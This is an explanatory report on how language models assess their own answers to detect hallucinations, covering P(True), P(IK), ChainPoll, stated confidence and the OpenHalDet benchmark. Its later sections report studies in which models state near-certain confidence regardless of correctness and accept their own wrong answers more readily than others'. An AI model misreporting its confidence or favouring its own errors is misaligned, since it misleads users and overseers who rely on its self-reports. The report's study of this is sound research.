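# Self-awareness methods for detecting hallucinations in language models, and their lack of step-by-step reasoning analysis

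## What it means for a model to check its own answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The text usually reads well whether or not it is true, so anyone who asks a model a medical or legal question needs a way to tell sound answers from false ones. They can compare the answer with a reference work, ask an expert, or use the model itself to check it. A user can ask the model whether its answer is true or how confident it is, and a researcher with access to the running model can turn its internal activity into a confidence score. In this report, self-assessment means any check whose score comes from the model's own judgement or internal activity. Such a check usually produces one score per answer and needs no reference answer at the time of use, which makes it attractive for questions that nobody has answered yet.

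### Hallucinations, traces and steps

Hallucination is the usual word for output that reads fluently but is false or unsupported. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it roughly this way, as does *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares 16 detectors across 17 datasets.

Researchers agree less than they seem to about what counts as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers from five major conferences with the word in their titles and found that only 35% required the error to be confident or plausible. Kim and colleagues would reserve the word for confident mistakes. A model that answers "perhaps 1893, but I am not sure" may be wrong, but the reader has a warning. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers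 should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated recent detectors, they found that the detectors flagged expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors. Under the looser definition, a test set full of hedged answers would therefore make a detector look better than it is. Li and colleagues drop abstentions before scoring, which removes plain refusals but perhaps not every hedged wrong answer.

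Suppose someone asks a model which opened first, the Eiffel Tower or the Brooklyn Bridge. Before answering, the model might write:

1. I need the opening dates of both structures.
2. The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, for the World's Fair in Paris.
3. The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1893.
4. 1889 is earlier than 1893, so the Eiffel Tower came first.

It then gives its final answer, "the Eiffel Tower". The bridge opened in 1883, so the answer is wrong. The four lines make up the reasoning trace, the text between the question and the final answer, and each line is a reasoning step. *Reasoning Denoiser* (Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, 2026) represents this division as a prompt p, a trace C = (c₁, …, c_K) and an answer a, where each c is an unbroken run of tokens. In the example, K is 4. The inference in step 4 is valid, but its conclusion is false only because it uses the wrong date from step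 3.

Sun and colleagues call this kind of failure a reasoning hallucination, in which a trace is coherent and persuasive but contains a factual or logical error that leads to a wrong conclusion. They consider it harder to catch than a false statement on its own because the surrounding argument makes the error seem credible.

Researchers have to decide how to divide a real reasoning trace into steps, because the steps are not numbered. Sun and colleagues split theirs at words such as "However" and "Alternatively", which tend to mark a change of direction, and then at the blank lines that their prompt had told the model to leave between steps. Another team could split the same text differently and reach a different conclusion about which step is wrong.

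Many language models will write out steps if a user asks for them. A reasoning model is trained to write a long trace of steps before it answers; early examples are OpenAI's o series and DeepSeek-R1. A trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*. Developers typically train these models by rewarding correct final answers, and Sun and colleagues object that this neglects the quality of the steps in between.

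Most detection research gives the whole response one label. Fang and colleagues set y = 1 if the final answer is a hallucination and y = 0 if it is truthful. The bridge example therefore gets a 1, which doesn't show that step 2 is true and step 3 is false. Other researchers have labelled single sentences or facts. Li and colleagues chose not to, because smaller units are hard to define consistently across question answering, summaries and code.

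### What there is to measure, and who can see it

Apart from the text itself, a running model offers three kinds of numbers from which a researcher can build a score.

Token probabilities are the easiest to understand. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. After "The Brooklyn Bridge opened in" it might give 0.5 to 1883 and 0.4 to 1893 (treating a year as one token), and the near tie would be a hint of trouble. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with everything before it in view:

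P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. This product shrinks as answers get longer, which is why many methods average over length. The averaged score still measures how likely the wording was. A true statement with ten natural phrasings can get a low probability for any one of them.

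A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model computes for a token at one of its layers. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) notes that a hidden state in LLaMA-3-8B, a fairly small open model, has 4,096 numbers, while the probability of the next token is a single number. The hidden state holds more information about the coming answer, but nobody can read it directly, so researchers either train a small classifier on hidden states or compare the hidden states of several answers.

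Attention weights describe how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. Within one attention unit the weights add up to 1. Fang and colleagues use them to connect the answer with the steps. For each token t that the last token of the answer can draw on, the weight is

weight(t) = exp(q·k_t / √ω) / Σ_u exp(q·k_u / √ω)

where q is a vector computed from the answer's last token, k_t a vector computed from token t, ω the length of these vectors, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens in view. Adding up the weights of the tokens in one step gives that step's score. If a step has three tokens with weights 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03, its score is 0.10. A high score means that the answer drew on the step, which is a different thing from the step being right. In the bridge example one would expect the false date in step 3 to receive plenty of attention.

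Li and colleagues sort detectors by how much access to the model they need. Black-box methods use only text, grey-box methods also use token probabilities, and white-box methods use hidden states or attention. A person using a commercial model through its ordinary interface is mostly limited to black-box methods, and does not always get all the text. OpenAI bills for the raw reasoning tokens of its hosted models but keeps them hidden, and supplies a summary on request. Anthropic also returns only a summary of Claude's reasoning, and many of its models return none by default. An outsider checking the steps would therefore be checking a summary, which might omit the line about 1893. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, do output the full trace, but OpenAI advises developers in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* not to show it to end users.

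Token probabilities have also become harder to get. When o3 and o4-mini were current, Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, listed log probabilities (the logarithms of token probabilities) as unsupported on reasoning models. In a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users quoted an error message that they were unsupported on some GPT-5 models too. Users could still get them from certain later versions, such as GPT-5.1, with reasoning effort set to "none". OpenAI's *model guidance* lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as lacking that setting, so this workaround seems unavailable for them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash had. Forum posts are weak evidence, and companies change these settings often.

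Reading hidden states and attention weights generally requires a copy of the model. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their own detector, and it affects the evidence on white-box methods generally. They ran their detection experiments on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Fang and colleagues used models with 8 and 32 billion. Outsiders cannot easily test how far such results carry over to the largest commercial models.

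### Ranking answers and stating the odds

Whatever a detector measures, it normally gives each answer a risk score. Researchers usually evaluate these scores with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one.

AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one hallucination and one correct answer, in which the hallucination has the higher risk score. Ties count as half. For example, a detector might give two hallucinations scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three correct answers scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, the exception being the hallucination at 0.4 and the correct answer at 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that guesses gets about 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

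AUROC summarizes performance across all possible cut-offs, so anyone acting on the scores must still choose one. Flagging everything above 0.35 catches both hallucinations but gives one false alarm. Raising the cut-off to 0.6 avoids the false alarm but misses one hallucination.

AUROC also does not measure overconfidence, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. The table shows the risk scores converted to confidence by subtracting them from 1, and then the same confidence values compressed into the range above 0.9.

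| Answer | Outcome | Risk score | Confidence | Squeezed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | hallucinated | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| B | hallucinated | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| C | correct | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| D | correct | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.97 |
| E | correct | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Average | 60% correct | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.96 |

Both confidence columns put the answers in the same order, so both have an AUROC of 0.83. The average in the first is 58%, close to the 60% of answers that are correct. In the second it is 96%, and a reader who took it at face value would trust these answers far too much. The opposite failure exists too. A model that attached 60% confidence to every one of the five answers would match its accuracy exactly and have an AUROC of 0.5, since all the pairs would be ties. (Five answers are far too few for a real test of calibration; researchers group large numbers of answers by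 confidence and compare each group's accuracy with it.)

Which property matters depends on the use. An editor with time to check only ten answers out of a hundred needs a good ranking, while a patient who reads "95% sure" needs calibration. The two are easy to confuse. Li and colleagues remark that a confidence number written out by the model is only as reliable as its calibration, but their main measure is AUROC, which measures how well such numbers rank answers and cannot detect whether they are too high.

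### The competing meanings of "self-awareness"

Three recent papers classify the same few techniques in conflicting ways. One is P(True), the probability a model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its proposed answer is true. EigenScore compares hidden states across several answers to the same question, and UQAC follows attention back from the answer through the reasoning trace.

| Method | Sun and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
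|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | uncertainty | self-evaluation (grey-box) | verbalized |
| Confidence stated in words or numbers | not compared | verbalized confidence (black-box) | verbalized |
| EigenScore | self-awareness | representation consistency (white-box) | consistency |
| UQAC | self-awareness | not compared | not compared |

P(True) begins with a question put to the model in words and ends with a token probability, so "verbalized" and "uncertainty" both describe part of it. Fang and colleagues use both labels. They list P(True) as verbalized among their experiments, but cite its source under probability-based uncertainty in their survey of earlier work. "Self-evaluation" is more misleading, because Sun and colleagues apply it to a different group of methods, those that generate repeated answers or have models vote on one another's output.

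Sun and colleagues use "self-awareness" to mean that a detector relies on the model's internal representations. Seo and colleagues define it more narrowly. Information extracted from a model after it has read a question is partly about the question and partly about the model, and they count only the second part as self-awareness. Suppose a model is strong in science and weak in history. A detector can score well by learning that the model often gets history questions wrong, without detecting whether the model has learned the particular fact. Seo and colleagues estimate how much such shortcuts contribute to the score and subtract that amount. If a detector scored 0.80 and the question alone accounted for 0.70, they would attribute the remaining 0.10 to self-awareness, assuming that the two contributions are approximately additive.

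They also prefer to test a model before it answers, since a detector that sees the answer may succeed by reading comprehension. They criticise the SelfAware dataset for testing whether models can spot unanswerable questions. One of its questions, "Do you like to go to the mountains?", has the same label however much the model has learned about mountains. By this standard, access to hidden states does not prove self-awareness, and EigenScore and UQAC would need evidence that their scores reflect more than the topic.

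Self-assessment is the broader term and covers P(True), stated confidence, EigenScore, UQAC and probes trained on hidden states, whether or not any of them amounts to awareness. When Sun and colleagues compared detectors on reasoning traces, they criticized a narrower class, which they called self-awareness methods, writing that these "perform competitively but lack explicit reasoning analysis."

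That sentence could mean several things. In the bridge example, a detector might give the answer a high risk score without pointing to step 3. It might give the same score with the trace deleted, which would mean it never used the reasoning. Or it might miss wrong answers that a detector built to examine steps would catch. A method can have one of these faults without the others. For example, a detector could rely heavily on step 3 and correctly mark the answer as risky, but still output only a single score for the whole answer, with no assessment of any step.

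## Asking the model whether its answer is true

The simplest way to have a model check an answer is to show it the question and answer, then ask whether the answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) turned the reply into a score called P(True), which researchers still use as a baseline.

### Reading a probability from the verdict

Applied to the bridge question, their prompt looks like this:

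```
Question: Which opened first, the Eiffel Tower or the Brooklyn Bridge?
Proposed Answer: the Eiffel Tower
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

Kadavath and colleagues measure the probabilities the model gives to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next token, without having it write an explanation. This score does not fall merely because the answer could be phrased in several ways, unlike the probability of the answer's exact wording.

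The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because the model leaves some for other tokens. Kadavath and colleagues give no formula for handling this. The usual one divides by the sum:

P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If the model assigns a probability of 0.72 to True, 0.18 to False and 0.10 to other tokens, P(True) is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80. The risk score is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20.

Li and colleagues skip the division. Their prompt tells the model to grade like a strict teacher and end with "Correct" or "Incorrect", and their risk score is one minus the probability of "Correct". This gives the example a risk of 0.28. Another answer, with 0.76 for True and 0.24 for False, has a risk of 0.24 under both rules, so it ranks as safer than the example without the division and riskier with it. Two papers that both report P(True) may therefore rank the same answers differently. When token probabilities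 are missing, Li and colleagues use the written verdict to assign a risk of 0 or 1, so the score can't show intermediate levels of risk.

### What the original experiments found

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic mainly tested models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters that were trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. They had already found that large models were well calibrated when choosing among lettered options. But that task only requires comparing the options, and replacing the last one with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration. So they asked the models to judge one answer at a time. On options written by people, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

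A model's own answers were harder for it to judge. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, Python programming and filling in a missing word. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be correct than the model's answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. But the probabilities were poorly calibrated unless the prompt included solved examples. On arithmetic, for instance, the largest model gave correct answers higher scores than wrong ones but scored nearly all answers above 0.5. Solved examples improved calibration more than AUROC.

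Showing the model more of its own attempts also helped. Kadavath and colleagues sampled five answers to a question, listed them as "brainstormed ideas", and asked the model whether one of them was true. In their example, the question asks for the third president of the United States. The list contains Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model has to judge Monroe. It can then compare Monroe with Jefferson, the correct answer. Performance improved significantly on all the short-answer tasks, but less on programming and mathematics, where answers are longer. The method probably helps little when all five samples contain the same mistake.

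Most people now use models that have been further trained as assistants, and Kadavath and colleagues found early signs that this training distorts the probabilities. An assistant model looked badly miscalibrated on multiple-choice tests until they raised its temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution, to 2.5. For a choice between two options, this divides the logarithm of the odds by 2.5, so 99% becomes about 86%. It doesn't change the order of the answers or the AUROC. They tried this on only three evaluations and warned that heavier training might distort the probabilities in ways that no such adjustment could correct.

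### Predicting success before there is an answer

P(True) requires a proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues also trained a model to estimate P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", which is the probability that it will answer correctly, judged from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the question appeared in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the opposite label, which trains the model to output about 0.67. The estimate comes from a small extra output unit, which they trained together with the rest of the model.

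The AUROC values below are for the 52-billion-parameter model. Neither version had trained on the school mathematics problems.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing words | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 |

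The model's training on trivia generalized well to arithmetic but poorly to filling in missing words. The model was often poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, even where the ranking was decent.

A high P(IK) could simply mean that a question is easy for everyone, the kind of shortcut that Seo and colleagues later tried to subtract. Kadavath and colleagues checked for this with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using only trivia questions that just one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only model B got right. Model B's corresponding averages were 0.477 and 0.409. Each model therefore had some information about itself in particular, but a gap of about six points is small.

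P(IK) also changes with other text in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer. On mathematics problems, Kadavath and colleagues added worked reasoning as a hint. Sound reasoning raised P(IK) more than reasoning that led to a wrong answer, although the faulty hints partly misled the model. P(IK) thus depended on the quality of the reasoning, but it cannot be used to locate a faulty step.

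### Letting the judge reason first

P(True) takes the verdict from the next token, so the model can't write out any reasoning first. In *ChainPoll*, Friel and Sanyal (2023) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether a text contained a hallucination and had it explain its reasoning before answering yes or no. They repeated the question, usually five times, and used the share of yes answers as the risk score, so four out of five gives 0.8. The method needs only text, so it still works when a company withholds token probabilities.

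The share of votes estimates a probability averaged over the explanations the judge might write:

P(yes | text) = Σ_r P(r | text) × P(yes | text, r)

Here r is one possible explanation. The token probability after a single explanation gives only the last factor for that r, and by then the explanation has usually settled the verdict. Voting accounts for the variation between explanations, but five votes are a small sample. The score can take only six values, so there are many ties, and if the true probability is 0.8, the score's standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 5), or about 0.18.

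Across four datasets, ChainPoll's average AUROC was 0.781, against 0.673 for the next best method. Friel and Sanyal attribute much of this to a prompt that demands a specific and systematic explanation. They compared it with an ordinary request to reason step by step:

| Dataset | Ordinary reasoning prompt | Detailed reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests to an assistant | 0.629 | 0.697 |
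| Trivia | 0.818 | 0.847 |
| Covid-19 questions with retrieved documents | 0.707 | 0.785 |
| Questions requiring counting or arithmetic over a passage | 0.537 | 0.794 |

Both versions use reasoning, so the table measures the effect of the prompt, not of reasoning itself. Careful instructions mattered most when the judge had to calculate and least on trivia, which mainly requires remembering a fact.

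GPT-3.5 Turbo also wrote most of the answers it judged, so this was largely self-assessment. GPT-4 supplied the correct labels for the trivia and Covid-19 datasets, so those scores partly measure agreement with a stronger model. Friel and Sanyal defend this by reporting that GPT-4 disagreed with their human annotators no more often than the annotators disagreed with one another. Independent tests would be stronger evidence, because Friel and Sanyal worked for Galileo, which uses ChainPoll in its product.

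ChainPoll also produces a written explanation of its verdict, which P(True) does not. In one case, the judge went through four retrieved documents in turn, found that none supported the response, and flagged it. Friel and Sanyal concede that such an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its verdict, but say a sound argument is still useful to the reader. However, the explanation assesses the finished response, and the score does not depend on whether the judge examined each step that led to it.

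In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) isolated the effect of reasoning more cleanly. They started with 26,803 sentences that state simple facts, such as that the musician Paul Mounsey comes from Scotland. A model paraphrased each sentence to make a true version, then changed one keyword to make a plausible false one, such as "Ireland" for "Scotland". The same model then judged whether each sentence contained misinformation. In one condition it answered yes or no immediately, and in the other it first went through the parts of the sentence.

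| Model | False sentences caught, without reasoning | With reasoning | Precision, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.9% | 58.2% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.3% | 58.4% | 86.8% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 52.4% | 68.5% | 84.8% | 89.2% |

Precision, the share of flagged sentences that really were false, barely changed for GPT-3.5 Turbo with reasoning, but false alarms rose. Since there were as many true sentences as false ones, we can infer that the model wrongly flagged about 4% of true sentences without reasoning and 11% with it. Some of the gain may therefore come from flagging more sentences in general, rather than from telling true and false ones apart better. Kadotani and colleagues report no AUROC, which would help to separate the two effects, but overall accuracy did rise from 59.0% to 73.5%.

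With reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo caught more than 80% of false sentences about geography and companies but less than 40% of those about people and entertainment. Detection was better when the things a sentence mentioned had more Wikipedia page views (a rank correlation of 0.574). Kadotani and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps a model retrieve facts it has already learned.

The model had the true sentence in front of it and falsified it on instruction, whereas a model usually hallucinates because it has the fact wrong or never learned it. To address this difference, Kadotani and colleagues blanked out the altered word and had the model fill it in. It produced the same false word 3.17% of the time, compared with 0.775% by chance. Since the model did not reproduce about 97% of the planted errors, the detection rates may be too optimistic for errors a model makes unprompted. The models are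 also several generations old.

### What the judge receives and returns

The methods differ in what they show the judge, but each gives one result for whatever it judges.

| Method | What the judge receives | What it writes before the verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(IK) | the question | nothing | one probability |
| P(True) | the question and an answer | nothing | one probability |
| P(True) with samples | the question, five sampled answers, and the one to judge | nothing | one probability |
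| P(True) on a written solution | the question and the full solution, including its steps | nothing | one probability |
| ChainPoll | the prompt, any documents in it, and the response | an explanation, usually five times over | share of yes votes |
| Sentence classification | one sentence, without a question | nothing, or an explanation | yes or no |

P(True) can take reasoning into account if the user supplies it. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues gave the judge whole written solutions to mathematics problems. Li and colleagues give it the model's full response, which includes the working when the task required it.

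In the bridge example, a judge given only "the Eiffel Tower" has to recall both opening dates. With the four-line trace under "Proposed Answer", it might detect that 1893 is wrong, or it might accept 1893, confirm that 1889 is earlier, and become more confident in a false answer. P(True) alone would not show which had happened.

### When the judge repeats the mistake

If a model wrote 1893 because it learned that date, it may repeat the date when asked to check its answer. Kadavath and colleagues suspected that models overrate the plausibility of their own answers, and observed that smaller models' answers were easier for models of every size to judge. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) cites several studies in which models failed to detect their own errors, at least under certain conditions.

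Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested P(True) on exactly the errors where one would expect trouble. They sampled 15 further answers to each question that a model got wrong. If all 15 had the same meaning as the original wrong answer, they counted it as a repeated error, and otherwise as a varying one. They then measured how well P(True) separated each kind from correct answers:

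| Model | Science, varying errors | Science, repeated errors | Trivia, varying errors | Trivia, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.763 | 0.625 | 0.802 | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.759 | 0.616 | 0.837 | 0.748 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.674 | 0.529 | 0.852 | 0.705 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.763 | 0.660 | 0.855 | 0.750 |

P(True)'s AUROC fell in all eight comparisons, by 0.09 to 0.15, and in one case almost to the level of guessing. The judge still detected some errors, though. A method that measures only how much the sampled answers differ in meaning fell much further, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.36–0.54. In the Qwen and Llama families, errors that varied between samples became rarer as models grew, but repeated errors did not. If that trend continues, a larger share of the remaining errors will be repeated ones, which P(True) handles worst.

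A judge could also accept a model's errors because it is lenient with every model. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao et al., 2026) separated leniency from partiality by having six models judge wrong answers from all six to questions about medical images, without revealing which model had written each answer. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. After adjusting for lenient judges and for errors that any judge would accept, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when it was the judge's own. At those odds ratios, a judge that accepted half of the other models' errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own. The models were small, and medical images may be an unusually hard case, since false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on them than on general image questions.

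One proposed remedy is to have the model review its answer in a new session. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the identical error when it came from outside. The average rate of this blind spot was 64.5% among the open models tested, and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes a new session so that the text arrives as outside input, but does not measure the blind spot directly. P(True) and ChainPoll already present the answer as outside input. Jin and colleagues did too, and their judges still favoured their own errors. A new session can remove the effect of where the text appears, but the judge still has the same gaps in its knowledge.

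Hiding the answer from the model does not solve this either. When Jin and colleagues had the model solve problems again without seeing its earlier wrong answers, it gave the same or a compatible answer in 79.0% of cases.

A different model is a more promising judge. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a repeated error. They improved detection by combining a classifier trained on the answering model's hidden states with one trained on another model's. Lu, Teehan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and had judges reason before giving a verdict. They measured a judge's gain as the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. Gains were smallest when models judged themselves and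 largest when the judge came from another model family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

A small gain does not prove that a model favors its own answers, though, because a model that has already checked its work while solving the problem may find little more in another pass. Lu and colleagues searched the written solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1 to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Using a second model also loses the main advantage of self-assessment, which is that the user needs only the model that wrote the answer.

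*Hard2Verify* (2025) had three of the strongest models of that year, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, judge solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Gemini had the most trouble catching errors in its own solutions. GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, so a strong model does not always find its own errors the hardest to catch.

Training may also help. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after training on that task, and that the skill carried over to another model's solutions. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), however, reports that larger models were not consistently better at verification. Larger Llama models accepted more of the correct answers but caught fewer of the wrong ones.

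Jin and colleagues also found a remedy that uses the same model without further training. The model solves the problem again without seeing its original answer. If the two answers disagree, it turns the disagreement into a narrow question about the image, such as which side a shadow is on. A fresh session answers that question without seeing either answer, and the original answer is kept only if the observation supports it. This lowered false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the answer. An earlier trial of the idea withdrew 23.9% of wrong acceptances but also 12.1% of right ones. The method also needs an image to look at again. For the bridge question, asking only for the year the bridge opened would still draw on the memory that produced 1893.

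## Asking the model to state its confidence

Users can ask a model how sure it is of its answer. The model states its confidence in plain text, so this check works with any commercial model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 2022, when Lin, Hilton and Evans taught GPT-3 to express its uncertainty in words. Tian and colleagues (2023) and Xiong and colleagues (2024) then found that simply asking for a number could give useful estimates, although Xiong and colleagues also found the numbers were often too high.

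### Turning a reply into a risk score

Li and colleagues ask the model for its confidence in a separate query after it has answered. They show it the question and its own answer, tell it to act as a strict evaluator, and ask for a single number between 0.0 and 1.0 for its confidence that the answer is completely correct.

Models do not always obey, so a small program has to find the number in the reply. It looks first for a number attached to a word such as "confidence", "score" or "certainty", and otherwise takes the last number that stands alone. It accepts decimals, percentages and scales up to 10 or 100, and converts them all to the range from 0 to 1. The risk score is then

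risk = 1 − stated confidence

If a model gets the bridge question wrong and then writes "0.95" or "95%", its false answer has a risk of only 0.05.

When the program finds no number, Li and colleagues assign a confidence of 0.5, which they call neutral. This choice can strongly affect the ranking. If a model gives nearly all its answers a confidence of 0.9 or more, most have a risk of 0.1 or less, so an answer with an unreadable confidence reply, at 0.5, ranks near the top for suspected hallucination. This raises the AUROC if unreadable replies mostly accompany wrong answers and lowers it if they mostly accompany correct ones.

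ffrench-Constant and colleagues use four-option questions and ask for the answer and the number in the same reply. They replace an unreadable reply or a refusal with a random option at 25% confidence. Dropping such replies, they argue, would flatter the models that refuse the hardest questions most often.

### Why the numbers run high

According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), assistant models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Their confidence is therefore poorly calibrated, and it also does little to separate wrong answers from right ones, because answers with the same number tie. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are wrong and the model gives 95% to 90 of the 100. Even if the other ten answers get lower numbers and are all wrong, the remaining 40 wrong answers tie with the right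 ones. The AUROC is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60.

The training text may be partly responsible. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. The paper argues this rather than testing it, but measurements inside models fit it fairly well. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found that a linear formula can extract a well-calibrated estimate of whether the answer is right from a model's hidden states. The model's written confidence corresponds to a different direction in the same space. The cosine similarity between the two was below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. So a model's hidden state could indicate that 1893 is doubtful while the model writes "95%".

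Miao and Ungar then used the internal estimate to steer the model's stated confidence, which lowered its calibration error. The correction requires access to hidden states, though, and anyone with that access could use the internal estimate directly.

### OpenHalDet's comparison of detectors

Li and colleagues built OpenHalDet because earlier researchers had tested their detectors on different models, questions and prompts, so nobody could compare the results. Its 17 datasets include eight for question answering and two each for mathematics and programming. The other five cover science problems, summaries, answers based on retrieved documents, use of software tools, and reading comprehension in many languages. Four models answered the questions: Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion. All 16 detectors then scored the same answers.

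GPT-4o-mini labeled each answer "correct", "hallucination" or "abstention" by comparing it with the reference answers and, where a dataset had them, known wrong answers. The labels therefore contain GPT-4o-mini's mistakes, and a correct answer that matches no reference may be labeled a hallucination.

The table gives the average AUROC over the datasets for some of the detectors.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
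|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.580 | 0.638 | 0.595 | 0.618 |
| P(True) | 0.672 | 0.697 | 0.718 | 0.706 |
| Similarity of repeated answers | 0.693 | 0.719 | 0.593 | 0.604 |
| Perplexity | 0.664 | 0.732 | 0.648 | 0.686 |
| EigenScore | 0.651 | 0.623 | 0.609 | 0.613 |
| Best classifier on hidden states | 0.755 | 0.784 | 0.757 | 0.757 |

For the third row, the model answers each question five more times, and a program called SelfCheckGPT measures how closely those answers match the original answer. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned, on average, to the tokens it wrote. Only the classifiers in the last row need training.

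Li and colleagues conclude that comparing repeated answers is generally more informative than asking the model for its confidence. This is clearly true for the Llama models. On the 3-billion-parameter model, comparing repeated answers scores 0.693 and stated confidence scores 0.580. The advantage disappears on the Qwen3 models, where the study's two other ways of comparing repeated answers beat stated confidence by at most three points. P(True) beats stated confidence on all four models, by 6 to 12 points.

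The gap in AUROC between stated confidence and P(True) varies a great deal by task. Each cell below gives the value for stated confidence first and P(True) second.

| Task | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.72 | 0.62 / 0.77 | 0.64 / 0.74 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.61 / 0.73 | 0.64 / 0.57 | 0.68 / 0.54 |
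| Summaries | 0.51 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 0.64 | 0.52 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.62 |
| Mathematics | 0.55 / 0.76 | 0.66 / 0.80 | 0.54 / 0.77 | 0.59 / 0.82 |
| Science problems | 0.51 / 0.58 | 0.63 / 0.66 | 0.59 / 0.71 | 0.51 / 0.71 |
| Programming | 0.54 / 0.77 | 0.59 / 0.69 | 0.57 / 0.65 | 0.61 / 0.62 |
| Tool use | 0.50 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.79 | 0.59 / 0.72 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.65 / 0.63 |

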